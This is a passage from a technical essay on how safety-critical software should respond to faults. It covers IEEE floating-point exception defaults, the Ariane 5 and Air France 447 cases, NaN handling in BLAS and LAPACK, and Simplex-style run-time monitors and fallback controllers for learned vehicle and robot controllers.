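Wrap-around keeps the lowest 16 bits and discards the rest. Sixteen bits have 65,536 patterns, so 40,000 becomes 40,000 − 65,536 = −25,536. Saturation gives 32,767, which is too small by 7,233 but has the right sign. If the value is a motor command, saturation makes the motor push less hard than intended, while wrap-around makes it push the wrong way.

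The IEEE default is weakest here. Kahan notes that the conversion counts as invalid, but an integer cannot be NaN, so the processor has to store an ordinary number. Intel's older floating-point instructions store −32,768. For an input of 40,000, that is further from the correct value than the wrapped result. Only the flag distinguishes it from a genuine −32,768, and the flag does not affect later arithmetic.

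### Would the default have saved Ariane 5?

Kahan and Darcy claimed that, under the default, the alignment software would have raised a flag and delivered an invalid result, the guidance programs would have ignored both, and the rocket would have flown on as planned.

The claim holds if nothing in flight used the alignment result. The rocket had flown normally while the alignment figures were meaningless, which is good evidence that nothing did.

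Substituting a value would have saved the flight only if the specification had also allowed the unit to continue. If the programmers had applied the shutdown rule to flags, checking them in every cycle and stopping the processor when one was set, the rocket would still have been lost, a few milliseconds later.

Any other rule that let the program continue would have worked equally well. Wrap-around and saturation would also have left a wrong number in a routine that no longer mattered, and the flag, the IEEE default's advantage over wrap-around, would have made no difference. Flight 501 is therefore good evidence against letting an unimportant calculation stop an important one. It provides little evidence about the quality of the IEEE substitute, because any substitute would have been harmless there. If the overflow had occurred in the attitude figures themselves, the flight program would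 have steered by an arbitrary integer unless someone had written code to check the flag.

Kahan and Darcy's account of the accident differs from the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's in several places. They wrote that control switched to a backup computer, which had the same data, but the Board found that the backup had already stopped. They also wrote that the trap dumped its debugging data into memory that the guidance programs were using, whereas the Board found that the active unit had sent it over the data bus. Finally, they attributed the overflow to strong acceleration, while the Board attributed it to horizontal velocity.

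These errors don't affect the claim about the default, because that claim concerns a flight on which the shutdown never happened. It is harder to defend their blaming Ada for disregarding the IEEE default, since the specification required the shutdown after an exception. Their moral, "A trap too often catches creatures it was not set to catch", applies better to the shutdown rule than to the language.

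### Servers that ran on invented values

In *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing* (2004), Martin Rinard and colleagues at MIT tested this approach on five widely used programs: the web server Apache, the mail server Sendmail, the mail readers Pine and Mutt, and the file manager Midnight Commander. All five had known memory errors. Certain inputs made them read or write outside the block of memory reserved for the data, which can crash a program or let an attacker take it over.

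The team compiled each program in three versions. The standard version had no checks. A second version checked every memory access and stopped at the first invalid one. The failure-oblivious version made the same checks but discarded invalid writes and returned made-up values for invalid reads.

Those invented values ran through the small integers, with 0 and 1 appearing most often because programs read them most. A constant would have been simpler but could have left one loop in Midnight Commander running forever, because the loop searched past the end of its memory for a slash character and stopped only when it found one.

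The failure-oblivious versions kept serving users when inputs triggered memory errors. Sendmail had a memory error every time it checked for work, so the version that halted at the first error was useless. Every version of Apache survived attacks because Apache replaces worker processes that die, but replacing them took time. Under attack, the failure-oblivious version handled nearly six times as many legitimate requests as the version that halted, and nearly five times as many as the standard one. The checks slowed Apache by a few per cent, though some operations in other programs took several times as long.

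Apache's error closely resembles the one on Ariane. The out-of-bounds writes recorded pieces of a web address that the server could not use later, so discarding them changed nothing. In Mutt, the lost data did matter, because discarding the writes cut short the name of a mail folder. The mail server replied that no such folder existed, so the substitution had turned an unanticipated error into one that Mutt already handled, in the same way as a mistyped folder name.

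These striking results carry over only in part to a controller. A server handles separate requests, so an error in one seldom affects the next, and Rinard's team attributed much of the success to this. In a controller, a wrong command moves the vehicle, and the next calculation starts from its new position. A user can also request a garbled web page again, but a controller that misses a braking command cannot go back and issue it on time.

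### How the evidence disappears

Kahan and Darcy themselves raise some of the best objections to continuing. They concede that infinities and NaNs can disrupt the logic of later steps and then disappear. For example, dividing a finite number by one that has overflowed to infinity gives zero, and the comparison NaN < 7 gives false. The program may then print a plausible answer that is quite wrong, with no sign of the error.

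Suppose a car should brake when the distance to an obstacle is less than 7 metres. A programmer can write "if the distance is less than 7, brake" or "if the distance is at least 7, carry on; otherwise brake". The two rules agree for every number. If the distance is NaN, both comparisons are false, so the first rule does not brake and the second does. The failure default therefore depends on a choice of wording that most programmers would consider a matter of taste. Kahan complained that some compilers treat the two forms as interchangeable when they optimise code, so even a programmer who deliberately chooses the second form may not get its behaviour.

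Kahan explains that some operations on a NaN must return something other than a NaN, because otherwise a program might as well stop at the first one. If a function gives the same answer whatever number the NaN stands for, it should return that answer. A comparison must also come out true or false, since the program has to take one branch or the other.

The flag should remain set after the substitution. A "less than" comparison with NaN raises the invalid flag, so a program that checks the flag can discover that something went wrong. Kahan and Darcy called Java's arithmetic dangerous because Java adopted the infinities and NaNs without the flags or the traps. Kahan also wanted a log of where in the program each suspicious event arose, so that a user could trace it afterwards.

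Programmers have had trouble getting at the flags ever since. In 1997, Kahan reported that most languages had no name for them and that compilers sometimes moved calculations past the instructions that read them. *Proposed Consistent Exception Handling for the BLAS and LAPACK* (Demmel, Dongarra and colleagues, 2022) does not rely on the flags, because the Fortran and C standards leave their availability to each implementation, and graphics processors and other accelerators may give no access to them. Kahan's position has a serious weakness as engineers have applied it, because nearly every machine substitutes a value and continues, but far fewer programs check the flag that was supposed to make this safe.

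Tools can recover some of the evidence. In *FlowFPX*, Allred, Li and colleagues (2024) describe one for the Julia language that records where each NaN or infinity begins, which operations pass it on and which ones "kill" it. They ran it on a simulation of ocean currents whose map had white patches where the current speeds should have been. The logs showed a number of about −1.5 × 10³¹ overflowing to infinity when squared, and a later step subtracting one infinity from another, which gives NaN.

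A NaN that disappears during a computation can do more harm than one that reaches the output. Allred and colleagues give a short function that is meant to find the largest number in a list by replacing its current best whenever the next entry is not less than or equal to it. Given 1, 5, NaN and 4, it returns 4 instead of 5, with no NaN in the output to signal the error. Any less-than-or-equal comparison with NaN is false, so the NaN replaces the 5, and then the 4 replaces the NaN.

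They also deliberately inserted NaNs into a widely used solver for differential equations. The solver detected the problem and printed a message that it would exit, but then it ran forever. The program had continued past the exception, and the NaN made the condition of an inner loop permanently false, so the list that had to be empty before the outer loop could end never got any shorter.

### A rule for the BLAS and LAPACK

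The BLAS (Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms) are routines for operations such as multiplying matrices, and LAPACK is a library built on them that solves systems of equations and finds eigenvalues. Much scientific and engineering software calls one or both. In earlier slides, *Improving Exception Handling in the BLAS and LAPACK*, Demmel, Dongarra and colleagues (2021) listed Ariane 5 and a driverless race car whose steering signal had become NaN among their reasons for wanting better exception handling.

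The BLAS already stop the program if a caller passes an impossible argument, such as a negative matrix size, but Demmel and colleagues think a floating-point exception should not stop it. Under their rule, the program should still finish, and a NaN or infinity should reach the output unless there is a good mathematical reason why it should not. LAPACK would also report the NaN or infinity to the caller.

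Existing libraries break this rule. One BLAS routine returns the position of the entry with the largest absolute value. For the list 0, NaN, 2 it returns 3, the position of the 2, but for NaN, 0, 2 it returns 1, the position of the NaN. Under the proposal, it would return the position of the first NaN if there is one, otherwise that of the first infinity, and otherwise that of the finite entry with the largest absolute value.

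Several such habits can combine to hide a NaN completely. Demmel and colleagues work through a pair of equations with an unusable coefficient:

1·x₁ + 0·x₂ = 0

NaN·x₁ + 2·x₂ = 1

LAPACK first looks for the larger of the two coefficients of x₁, and because every comparison with NaN is false, it selects the 1. To eliminate x₁ from the second equation, it should replace the 2 with 2 − NaN × 0, which is NaN. But the routine skips multiplications by zero to save time, so the 2 stays unchanged, as does the 1 on the right-hand side. The library then divides 1 by 2 and returns x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.5, without indicating that one of the coefficients was NaN.

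This answer is correct if NaN stands for an unknown finite number, because zero times any finite number is zero. If NaN could also stand for infinity, the product is undefined, so IEEE 754 makes 0 × NaN equal NaN. The proposal follows the standard, which is safer because the library cannot determine where the NaN came from. The proposal would forbid most of these shortcuts, although a caller could still remove the zeros in advance.

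The proposal could not make every library behave identically. Suppose that x is so large that x + x overflows, and a program adds x, x, −x and −x. The result can be positive infinity, negative infinity, NaN or the correct answer of zero, depending on the order of the additions, which parallel computers may change from one run to the next. The proposal therefore accepts either an infinity or a NaN as a warning. It also lets an algorithm handle its own exceptions. One LAPACK eigenvalue routine checks for NaN only every 128 steps, because checking at every step would slow down the usual case, in which no NaN occurs.

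For reporting, new versions of the LAPACK routines were designed to let the caller choose how much to check: nothing, the traditional errors only, the inputs and outputs as well, or every LAPACK routine called along the way. This was the ninth design. Users' requests ranged from code that never gives a surprising wrong answer to the removal of all checks, and many users wanted no changes to their existing programs.

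Progress since then has been slow. Pereira (2022), in *Exception handling for the BLAS and LAPACK*, tested the largest-entry routines in eight versions of six libraries, and only a trial version of LAPACK 3.11 passed for both real and complex numbers. One version from the BLIS project and one from Intel passed for real numbers only. Demmel, Li and colleagues later mentioned a funding proposal, a planned working group and discussions in two standards committees in *How to grade the accuracy of an implementation of the BLAS*. They said the chief obstacle is that the inconsistent behaviour is itself the standard, and is sometimes much faster.

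The rule is harder to state for sparse matrices, which store only their non-zero entries. *Interface for Sparse Linear Algebra Operations* (2024) notes that a NaN in a vector should have no effect if it would be multiplied only by unstored zeros, because users expect the program to skip those. But some programs store a few zeros explicitly to gain speed, and the NaN would then reach the result. Demmel and colleagues suggested offering a "paranoid" version that handles exceptions consistently and a "reckless" one that runs as fast as possible.

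Testing has advanced further. *EXCVATE* (Vanover, Demmel and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that fakes exceptions inside library routines and uses a constraint solver to look for inputs that would really cause a failure. *When Numerical Code Silently Fails* (Vanover, 2026) gives an example involving changes made by the compiler and an Intel instruction for finding the larger of two numbers. If either number is NaN, the instruction returns the second, so their order decides whether the NaN survives. *How to grade the accuracy of the BLAS* (Demmel, Henry and colleagues, 2026) provides tests that grade matrix multiplication for accuracy but leaves exception handling to future work.

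### What substitution asks of a learned controller

A neural network consists largely of matrix multiplications, so a single NaN among the sensor readings spreads through it quickly. In a typical first layer, every unit multiplies each reading by a weight and adds up the results, so every sum becomes NaN. In many networks, each unit then keeps its sum if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero.

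If the programmer has written this step as "if the sum is greater than zero, keep it; otherwise use zero", NaN fails the comparison and is replaced with zero. Every unit in the layer then outputs zero, so the steering command depends only on constants learned by the later layers and stays the same wherever the road goes. Because the command is an ordinary number, a check on the output will pass it. Other ways of coding this step let the NaN through to the command, where a check can catch it.

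The code that limits the command can also hide a NaN. Suppose the steering must not exceed 30 degrees, and the rule is "if the command is less than 30, use it; otherwise use 30". The test is false for a NaN, so the rule replaces it with 30 degrees, the maximum steering command.

A learned controller that continues after exceptions therefore needs to test explicitly for NaN and infinity, both in sensor readings before they enter the network and in the command before any limit applies. A few dozen comparisons add almost nothing to the millions of multiplications in a large network. The main processor's exception flags are a poor alternative because many networks run on graphics processors, whose arithmetic those flags don't record. According to an announcement for a meeting of FPTalks, a series of talks on floating-point arithmetic, the question of which exceptional values graphics-processor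 code can soundly replace with normal ones "remains unsolved".

Engineers also have to decide where to substitute. Kahan could presubstitute y in sin(xy)/x because y is the mathematically correct value. Engineers have no comparable value for a unit in the middle of a network, since its output usually has no meaning they could look up. Substitutes belong at the network's inputs and outputs, where the numbers are speeds, distances and steering angles.

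A substituted reading is safe only if the network responds sensibly to it. If zero replaces a missing speed reading, for example, the network receives the same value as when the car is standing still. Developers can prepare for this by blanking out sensor readings at random during training and giving the network an extra input that marks a reading as missing. This input serves the same purpose as an IEEE exception flag, but the network receives it in every cycle and can learn to use it. Developers still have to test how well the network drives on substituted readings, because training does not guarantee that it has learned to handle them.

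Some networks carry an internal state from one cycle to the next. If a NaN enters that state and isn't removed, every later state will be NaN too, even after the sensor recovers. The surrounding program therefore also has to keep a copy of the last good state and restore it, and it needs a prepared command to send in the meantime.

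## The case for handing over to a simpler controller

A command chosen in advance suits only the situation its designer had in mind. Full braking is a sensible default for a car closing on an obstacle, but a poor one if a lorry is close behind. Sending no command has the same weakness, because the safe response depends on the system's speed, its position and what lies ahead. Engineers who favour handing over to a simpler controller therefore keep that controller running alongside the main one. It computes a safe command from current sensor data in every cycle and is simple enough to analyse thoroughly beforehand.

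*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Holding the last command or sending none would have kept it in the dive. An automatic system predicted the collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The untrusted controller here was a person, but the same arrangement works for a neural network.

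### The Simplex architecture

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered. Sha's slogan for it, "using simplicity to control complexity", was also the title of a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008), in a doctoral thesis under Sha, described Simplex as combining two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the handover with sorting. Suppose a programmer has a slow sorting program that has been proved correct and a fast one that has not. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the list but not add, delete or change items, then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The user always gets a sorted list, usually quickly.

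Commands to a vehicle are harder to check, because often nobody can say whether a steering angle of four degrees is correct. Sha instead checks the state that the command would lead to. If the simple controller could still recover from that state, the system can safely carry out the command, whether or not it was a good one.

Simplex therefore has three parts. The untrusted controller, here the learned one, does the job as well as it can and needs no proof. The fallback controller does less but comes with a proof. The monitor decides in each cycle whose command reaches the actuators. Because the safety argument rests on the monitor and the fallback, engineers can retrain or replace the network without redoing that argument. This was Simplex's original attraction, since engineers first proposed it for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture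 to Enhance Safety*, 2025).

Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can fly it stably.

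Sha also says engineers have to verify that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part or the switching software, that the simple part runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the designers assumed. The inertial units on Flight 501 failed the first requirement, so even a fallback controller in the on-board computer would have had no attitude data to steer by.

### The recoverable set and the switching rule

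Let x be the state of the system, for example a car's speed and its distance from an obstacle. The safe set S contains every state in which nothing unacceptable is happening at that moment. For the car, these are the states in which the distance is greater than zero.

The recoverable set R is smaller:

R = {x : if the fallback takes over at x, the state stays in S from then on}

Terminology varies here. Hobbs and colleagues call S the constraint set and use "safe set" for R.

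A state in S but outside R is safe now but will inevitably become unsafe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles an hour toward a wall two feet away. It has not hit anything yet, but no driver or controller could stop it in time. A monitor that checks only whether the present state is safe will therefore react too late.

Now let u be the learned controller's command, b(x) the fallback's command, and F(x, u) the state that u would produce by the monitor's next check. The switching rule is:

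- if F(x, u) is in R, send u;
- otherwise, send b(x).

A system that starts in R and follows this rule never leaves it. When the monitor accepts u, it has already checked that the next state is in R. When it rejects u, the fallback acts from a state in R, and by definition its whole path from there is safe, so the next state is also in R. The proof holds however the learned controller chose u, even if u were a random number, provided that F is accurate. If wind, friction or sensor error makes the next state uncertain, the monitor has to check every state that could follow and hand over if any of them lies outside R.

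Engineers can compute R in advance. This makes the check during operation very quick, but the computation becomes intractable for complex systems with many variables. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback from the predicted state and check whether it safely reaches a condition that engineers know it can hold indefinitely. This may be standing still for a car, circling for an aeroplane, or an orbit that stays clear of its neighbour for a spacecraft. Simulation works better for complex systems and changing surroundings, but its predictions get less accurate the further ahead they run.

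### A car approaching an obstacle

Suppose a car's fallback controller brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds. At a speed of v metres a second, the car needs this distance to stop:

0.3v + v²/(2 × 6)

At 20 m/s, the car travels 6 metres during the delay and 33.3 metres while braking, about 39.3 metres in total. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and the car travels 2 metres between checks.

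With the obstacle 43 metres ahead, the learned controller asks to hold its speed. At the next check the car will be 41 metres away and still able to stop, so the monitor accepts the command. At 41 metres the learned controller asks again. This time the car would end up 39 metres away, about 30 centimetres too close to stop, so the monitor has to hand over now. The fallback brakes and the car stops with about 1.7 metres to spare. (Part of the delay has passed by the check after that, so a strict version of the rule also has to keep track of when braking began.)

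The decision depends on the command as well as the distance. At 42 metres, the learned controller may hold the car's speed, because the car would still have 40 metres left. If the controller commands an acceleration of 3 m/s², the monitor has to reject the command, because the car would be just under 40 metres away at 20.3 m/s, and from that speed it needs 40.4 metres.

The other two failure defaults do much worse from 41 metres. The figures below assume that a car without commands coasts and loses 0.5 m/s every second.

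| Response at 41 m and 20 m/s | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The fallback brakes | The car stops 1.7 m short of the obstacle |
| No command, and the car coasts | It hits the obstacle at about 19 m/s |
| Repeat the last command, "hold speed" | It hits the obstacle at 20 m/s, two seconds later |
| Repeat the last command, "brake at 2 m/s²" | It hits the obstacle at about 15 m/s |

If the car's brakes engaged whenever commands stopped, sending no commands would work as well here as switching to the fallback controller. The car would still need a monitor to cut off a network that had misjudged the road.

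The fallback may also need more actuator authority than the controller it replaces, so that it can brake or steer harder. Suppose the designers limit the learned controller's braking to 3 m/s² for the passengers' comfort. If the fallback has the same limit, the car needs 72.7 metres to stop, and the monitor has to intervene at nearly 75 metres. If the fallback can brake at 6 m/s², the monitor can wait until 41.3 metres. The fallback has only the remaining distance in which to shed whatever speed the learned controller has built up. The F-16's recovery manoeuvre is a 5 g pull for much the same reason.

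### Shields and safety filters

A Simplex monitor hands the whole system to another controller, while a shield replaces only the forbidden command. If a network can choose to accelerate, hold speed or brake, the shield blocks any option that leads outside R and substitutes one that doesn't. A safety filter applies the command closest to the network's original among those that keep the system recoverable. Writers use these terms loosely, and Hobbs and colleagues also count Simplex as a "safety filtering" approach.

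The car shows how a filter differs from a switch. Ignoring the delay, its margin is h = d − v²/12, where d is the distance to the obstacle and v²/12 the braking distance. A common type of filter limits how fast the margin may shrink, and the limit tightens as the margin runs out. In the simplest version, a margin of 10 metres may shrink by at most 10 metres a second. For the car, this works out as an upper limit on the acceleration a:

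a ≤ 6(h/v − 1)

At 20 m/s and 53.3 metres from the obstacle, the margin is 20 metres and the acceleration limit is zero, so the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. If it is still travelling at 20 m/s at 43.3 metres, the filter makes it brake at 3 m/s² or harder. At 33.3 metres the margin is zero and the filter applies the full 6 m/s². A Simplex monitor would not intervene until about 35 metres, and would then brake as hard as it could. The filter gives a smoother ride but starts to intervene almost 20 metres earlier. Its designers can delay the intervention by letting the margin shrink faster, but the car must then brake harder later.

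Researchers disagree about which method makes the controls chatter, or jump back and forth. Hobbs and colleagues associate chatter with switching and say that filters eliminate it. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, give chatter as a reason to avoid filters, because small changes near the boundary can turn the constraint on and off repeatedly. Both methods can cause chatter, but a switch has a simple remedy: the monitor can leave the fallback in charge until the system meets a separate release condition. The F-16's system, for example, keeps control until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

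Jäger and colleagues' better objection to filters is that the search for the nearest safe command can fail or take too long. They also consider blending, which takes a weighted average of the two controllers' commands. Blending is smooth but hard to prove safe, because the commands can cancel out. If one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the average can send the vehicle straight into the tree.

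### Tests on learned controllers

Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, tested several designs on ten long robot tasks, running 600 simulated episodes for each design. In every design, a learned policy proposed the robot's movements. One design added a simple geometric check for collisions one step ahead. Another used a full shield, which also checked whether the robot could still stop after the movement and whether it met joint limits, stability requirements and other constraints. The last combined the shield with a learned model that predicted the outcome of each candidate movement and ranked those the shield allowed.

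| Design | Task success | Collisions | Robot stuck | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| With one-step check | 53% | 11% | 14% | 6% |
| With full shield | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| With full shield and ranking | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |

Collisions fell from 11% to 4%, as one would expect from a monitor that checks for recoverable states as well as safe ones, though the full shield's other checks may account for part of the drop. The shield alone also left the robot stuck more often. Ranking more than made up for this, and the 7-point gain in task success over the shield alone is unlikely to be due to chance.

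Ranking without a shield reached 59% success with 9% collisions. The full design's 3-point advantage in success could easily be luck, so the best reason to keep the shield is the drop in collisions to 3%. Zhong and colleagues guarantee only that every movement satisfies the shield's model of the robot and its surroundings, so the remaining collisions presumably involved something the model left out or got wrong.

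Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, corrupted the high-level commands of a simulated car that had to pass checkpoints, avoid restricted zones and arrive before its fuel budget ran out. In a small pilot with 36 runs per design, a ready-made neural network issued the commands. The network alone completed 10 missions. With a Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety, the car switched to its fallback about 1.5 times a run and completed 9. When the monitor also predicted whether the car could still finish the mission, the car switched about 7 times a run and completed 27.

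The network had learned to drive on a highway and had no training for these missions, so its low score is weak evidence about learned controllers in general. The comparison between the monitors is more useful. A monitor enforces only the limits specified in S, and a car can skip a checkpoint without breaking any of the usual ones.

In the larger experiment, where a rule-based planner issued the commands, 30 of the 108 runs with the better monitor failed, even though the fallback had activated in all 30. The fallback could only slow down and follow its lane, which was often not enough in dense traffic. Tsai and Hariri attribute most of the failures to this limited authority. In 24 of the 30, the car also failed on ordinary driving safety. By the standard of the switching rule, a fallback that activates and then fails has taken over outside its recoverable set, either because the monitor acted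 too late or because nobody had worked out what the fallback could do.

Jäger and colleagues went beyond simulation and tested a wheeled robot that followed a path. Its learned controller was trained to imitate demonstrations, and its fallback was a conventional path-tracking method. They reported that the architecture shielded the learned controller and kept the robot safe when they injected faults. The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average to decide and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control period.

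### Stop, recover, replan, call a human

Simplex in its basic form has one fallback, but Zhong and colleagues propose an ordered list for when the shield has rejected every movement on offer:

1. Stop, using a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified for every state in the robot's operating range.
2. Recover, by reversing along the recent path to the last state in which the shield allowed some movement.
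3. Replan, by asking for more candidate movements, over a shorter time and with more variety.
4. Call a human to operate the robot remotely, and record what happened for later analysis.

As described, the robot tries these in order until one succeeds. Read literally, this means it would never get past the first, the stop, which is supposed to be available at all times. The list makes more sense as one safety measure followed by three ways to get moving again. The robot can wait for a human operator because it is already standing still.

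The order also explains why the shield checks stopping distance. A movement may avoid every obstacle and still leave the robot moving too fast, or too badly placed, to brake in time. The first fallback, stopping, would then no longer work, so the shield blocks such movements.

Zhong and colleagues also separate the shield's urgent checks from the slower learned ranking. The shield took 14 milliseconds on the robot's own computer, while a complete decision with the ranking typically took 590. The robot never waits for the ranking. If it is late, the shield checks the policy's own proposals, and the robot continues with poorer choices under the same constraints.

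### Over-cautious switching

A monitor that intervenes too often makes the learned controller pointless, and adding a margin for error makes it intervene more often. Suppose the car can brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet road, so it needs 56 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If engineers calculated R for a dry road, the fallback would take over 41 metres from the obstacle, and the car would hit it at about 11 m/s. If they calculated R for a wet road, the monitor would intervene at 58 metres even in dry weather, almost 17 metres earlier than necessary.

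People may respond to unnecessary interventions by switching the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably get the F-16's system switched off. Its designers therefore ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds left.

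False alarms can also be hard to measure. Tsai and Hariri found that when they injected no faults, their monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, depending on how far ahead it predicted. The rate rose as the predictions got longer, then fell sharply for the longest ones. These figures are only a rough guide, because the mission success rates in that test are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests very few runs.

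Researchers have proposed several remedies. In one, Jäger and colleagues divide the possible conditions into smaller ranges at the design stage, then assemble the recoverable set for the current conditions at run time. The car could then use the dry-road distance whenever it can reliably detect that the road is dry.

The monitor can also choose among several fallbacks, since a state is recoverable if any one of them can handle it. For example, at 30 metres from the obstacle, the car can no longer stop in time and would hit it at over 10 m/s even under full braking. But if it can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s² after the same 0.3-second delay, shifting two metres takes 1.2 seconds, or 24 metres of road, so the car is still recoverable if the lane beside it is empty. But engineers then have to verify each fallback and also the switches between them, because rapid switching can make a system unstable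 even if every controller is stable alone.

Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues instead adapt the architecture to the advanced controller as it runs, to keep that controller in charge as much as possible. They still verify the fallback beforehand.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), co-authored by Sha, criticizes an earlier design for self-driving cars whose only override was a full stop. In the newer design, when a command from the learned layer breaks safety constraints, the safety layer first sends back the list of broken constraints and requests a new command. It overrides the learned layer only if the new command also fails. The safety proof still holds because the new command has to pass the same check.

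Querying the learned layer again takes time, however. If it needed the 590 milliseconds that Zhong and colleagues measured for a full decision, a car at 20 m/s would travel nearly 12 metres before the new decision arrived, so the monitor would have to detect the problem that much earlier. Querying again therefore suits a planner that chooses a route several seconds ahead better than a network that steers from moment to moment.

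### The cost of verification

Simplex lets engineers rely on a main controller they haven't fully verified, but they must still verify the monitor and the fallback. Hobbs and colleagues warn that these additions increase expense and complexity, and introduce more parts that can fail and more openings for attackers. They advise against Simplex if a simple controller could do the whole job, or if engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* adds that each system needs its own switching rule.

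The proof also has to show that the fallback acts in time. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, complain that existing methods for designing fallbacks set no real-time deadline for correcting a dangerous course. A fallback proven to steer a car back into its lane eventually may still do so too late to avoid an oncoming lorry.

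Supporters of Simplex reply that a simple monitor, such as one that compares speed with distance, is equally easy to verify whether it supervises ten lines of code or a model with billions of parameters. Nobody has a practical way to verify the large model directly, so for many tasks the realistic alternative is to run it with no proof of safety.

Engineers can even leave the fallback unverified. In a method that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the fallback may be anything, including another neural network, as long as it proposes a complete escape path in each cycle. The monitor simulates each path and stores it if it is safe. If the fallback later fails to find a new safe path, the system follows the last stored one. Only the monitor and its simulation have to be right, but an error in the simulation removes the protection.

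Regulators need an agreed way to judge such designs. Run-time assurance is the general name for arrangements like Simplex, and ASTM, a standards organisation, has published F3269, its first standard for using it in unmanned aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues present it as a near-term route to certification. The standard's architecture allows several recovery functions side by side, for example to keep a drone away from other aircraft, the ground and no-fly zones. If two are needed at once, the switching logic has to prioritise one. One experimental system deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so it may enter a no-fly zone to avoid hitting the ground. A second version of F3269 also allows for filters that do not switch controllers.

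### Tasks with no known fallback

Simplex requires a safe set that someone can write down and a controller that stays in it. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, applied ideas from robot safety to conversational systems, including one for autism therapy at home and one for calming pupils in schools. A second model checks each proposed reply and can block it, trigger a new one or redirect the conversation. They do not claim a formal guarantee, because the system cannot determine a person's state of mind with certainty and social norms are hard to turn into exact limits. These systems also have no equivalent of braking, since a bland or evasive answer can make a distressed person feel dismissed.

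Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by giving the learned part a narrower job. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose using large general-purpose models to interpret scenes and help with planning in cars and drones, without directly controlling the vehicles. A learned controller would still issue commands, backed by a Simplex monitor and a verified fallback.

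They can also restrict how the system operates until a fallback exists. The safety layer that Bansal and colleagues build on uses a laser scanner with a detection method guaranteed to find any obstacle above a certain height, which increases with distance. For obstacles of a given size, this determines how far ahead detection is guaranteed, and therefore the highest speed from which the car is guaranteed to stop in time. The car in the earlier example needs 41.3 metres of reliable detection at 20 m/s but only 12.3 at 10 m/s, counting the 0.1 seconds between checks. A driverless car with poor sensors can therefore have a sound fallback if it drives slowly. A rocket can't slow down in the same way, because it has to keep accelerating once it has left the pad.

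## When halting is itself the hazard

Halting a controller is safe if the machine then comes to rest, or at least does no harm until something else takes over. An industrial robot arm usually comes to rest. Electric current holds its joint brakes open against springs, so the brakes close and lock the arm in place when the power goes off. Train brakes follow the same principle. Halting can still be dangerous even for these machines. An arm that locks while pressing someone against a wall keeps pressing, and a burning train should normally leave a tunnel before it stops.

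A rocket cannot stop in mid-flight, and an aircraft needs forward speed to stay up. A car can stop, but traffic keeps arriving behind it. Suppose a car halts in the fast lane just past a bend, and the next driver, travelling at 30 metres a second, first sees it from 100 metres away. If that driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², they need 120 metres to stop, so they hit the stationary car at over 15 metres a second.

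Whether a halt is safe also depends on the time between the fault and the harm. A handover works only if

time to detect the fault + time to take over + time to correct the course < time until harm

Flight 501 broke up a little over two seconds after its first inertial unit shut down. A car can have even less time. If its steering stays straight as it enters a bend with a radius of 500 metres at 30 metres a second, the car drifts a metre sideways in about one second, too soon for a passenger to look up and take the wheel. On a straight, empty road, the same car with the same fault has much longer. Engineers therefore cannot determine the time until harm from the design alone, because it also depends on the surroundings.

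### Air France 447

Kahan's most striking example of a harmful halt is the Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, though an airliner in cruise has more time after a halt than a rocket does. It can fly on for a while with nobody steering. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, France's air accident investigator, puts the death toll at 228, made up of 216 passengers and 12 crew. Scientific American's *Dealing with the unexpected*, a 2013 account of Kahan's views, wrongly gives 288.

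The A330 measures its airspeed with three Pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked them, and the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot's computers need at least two sets of air data that they classify as valid. The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05 because the readings disagreed.

All three kinds of failure default acted within about five seconds. The autopilot halted. The system that adjusts engine thrust also disconnected, which substituted a fixed value by locking the thrust at its last setting. The flight control computers switched to a simpler rule for turning stick movements into control-surface movements. This rule lacked the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift.

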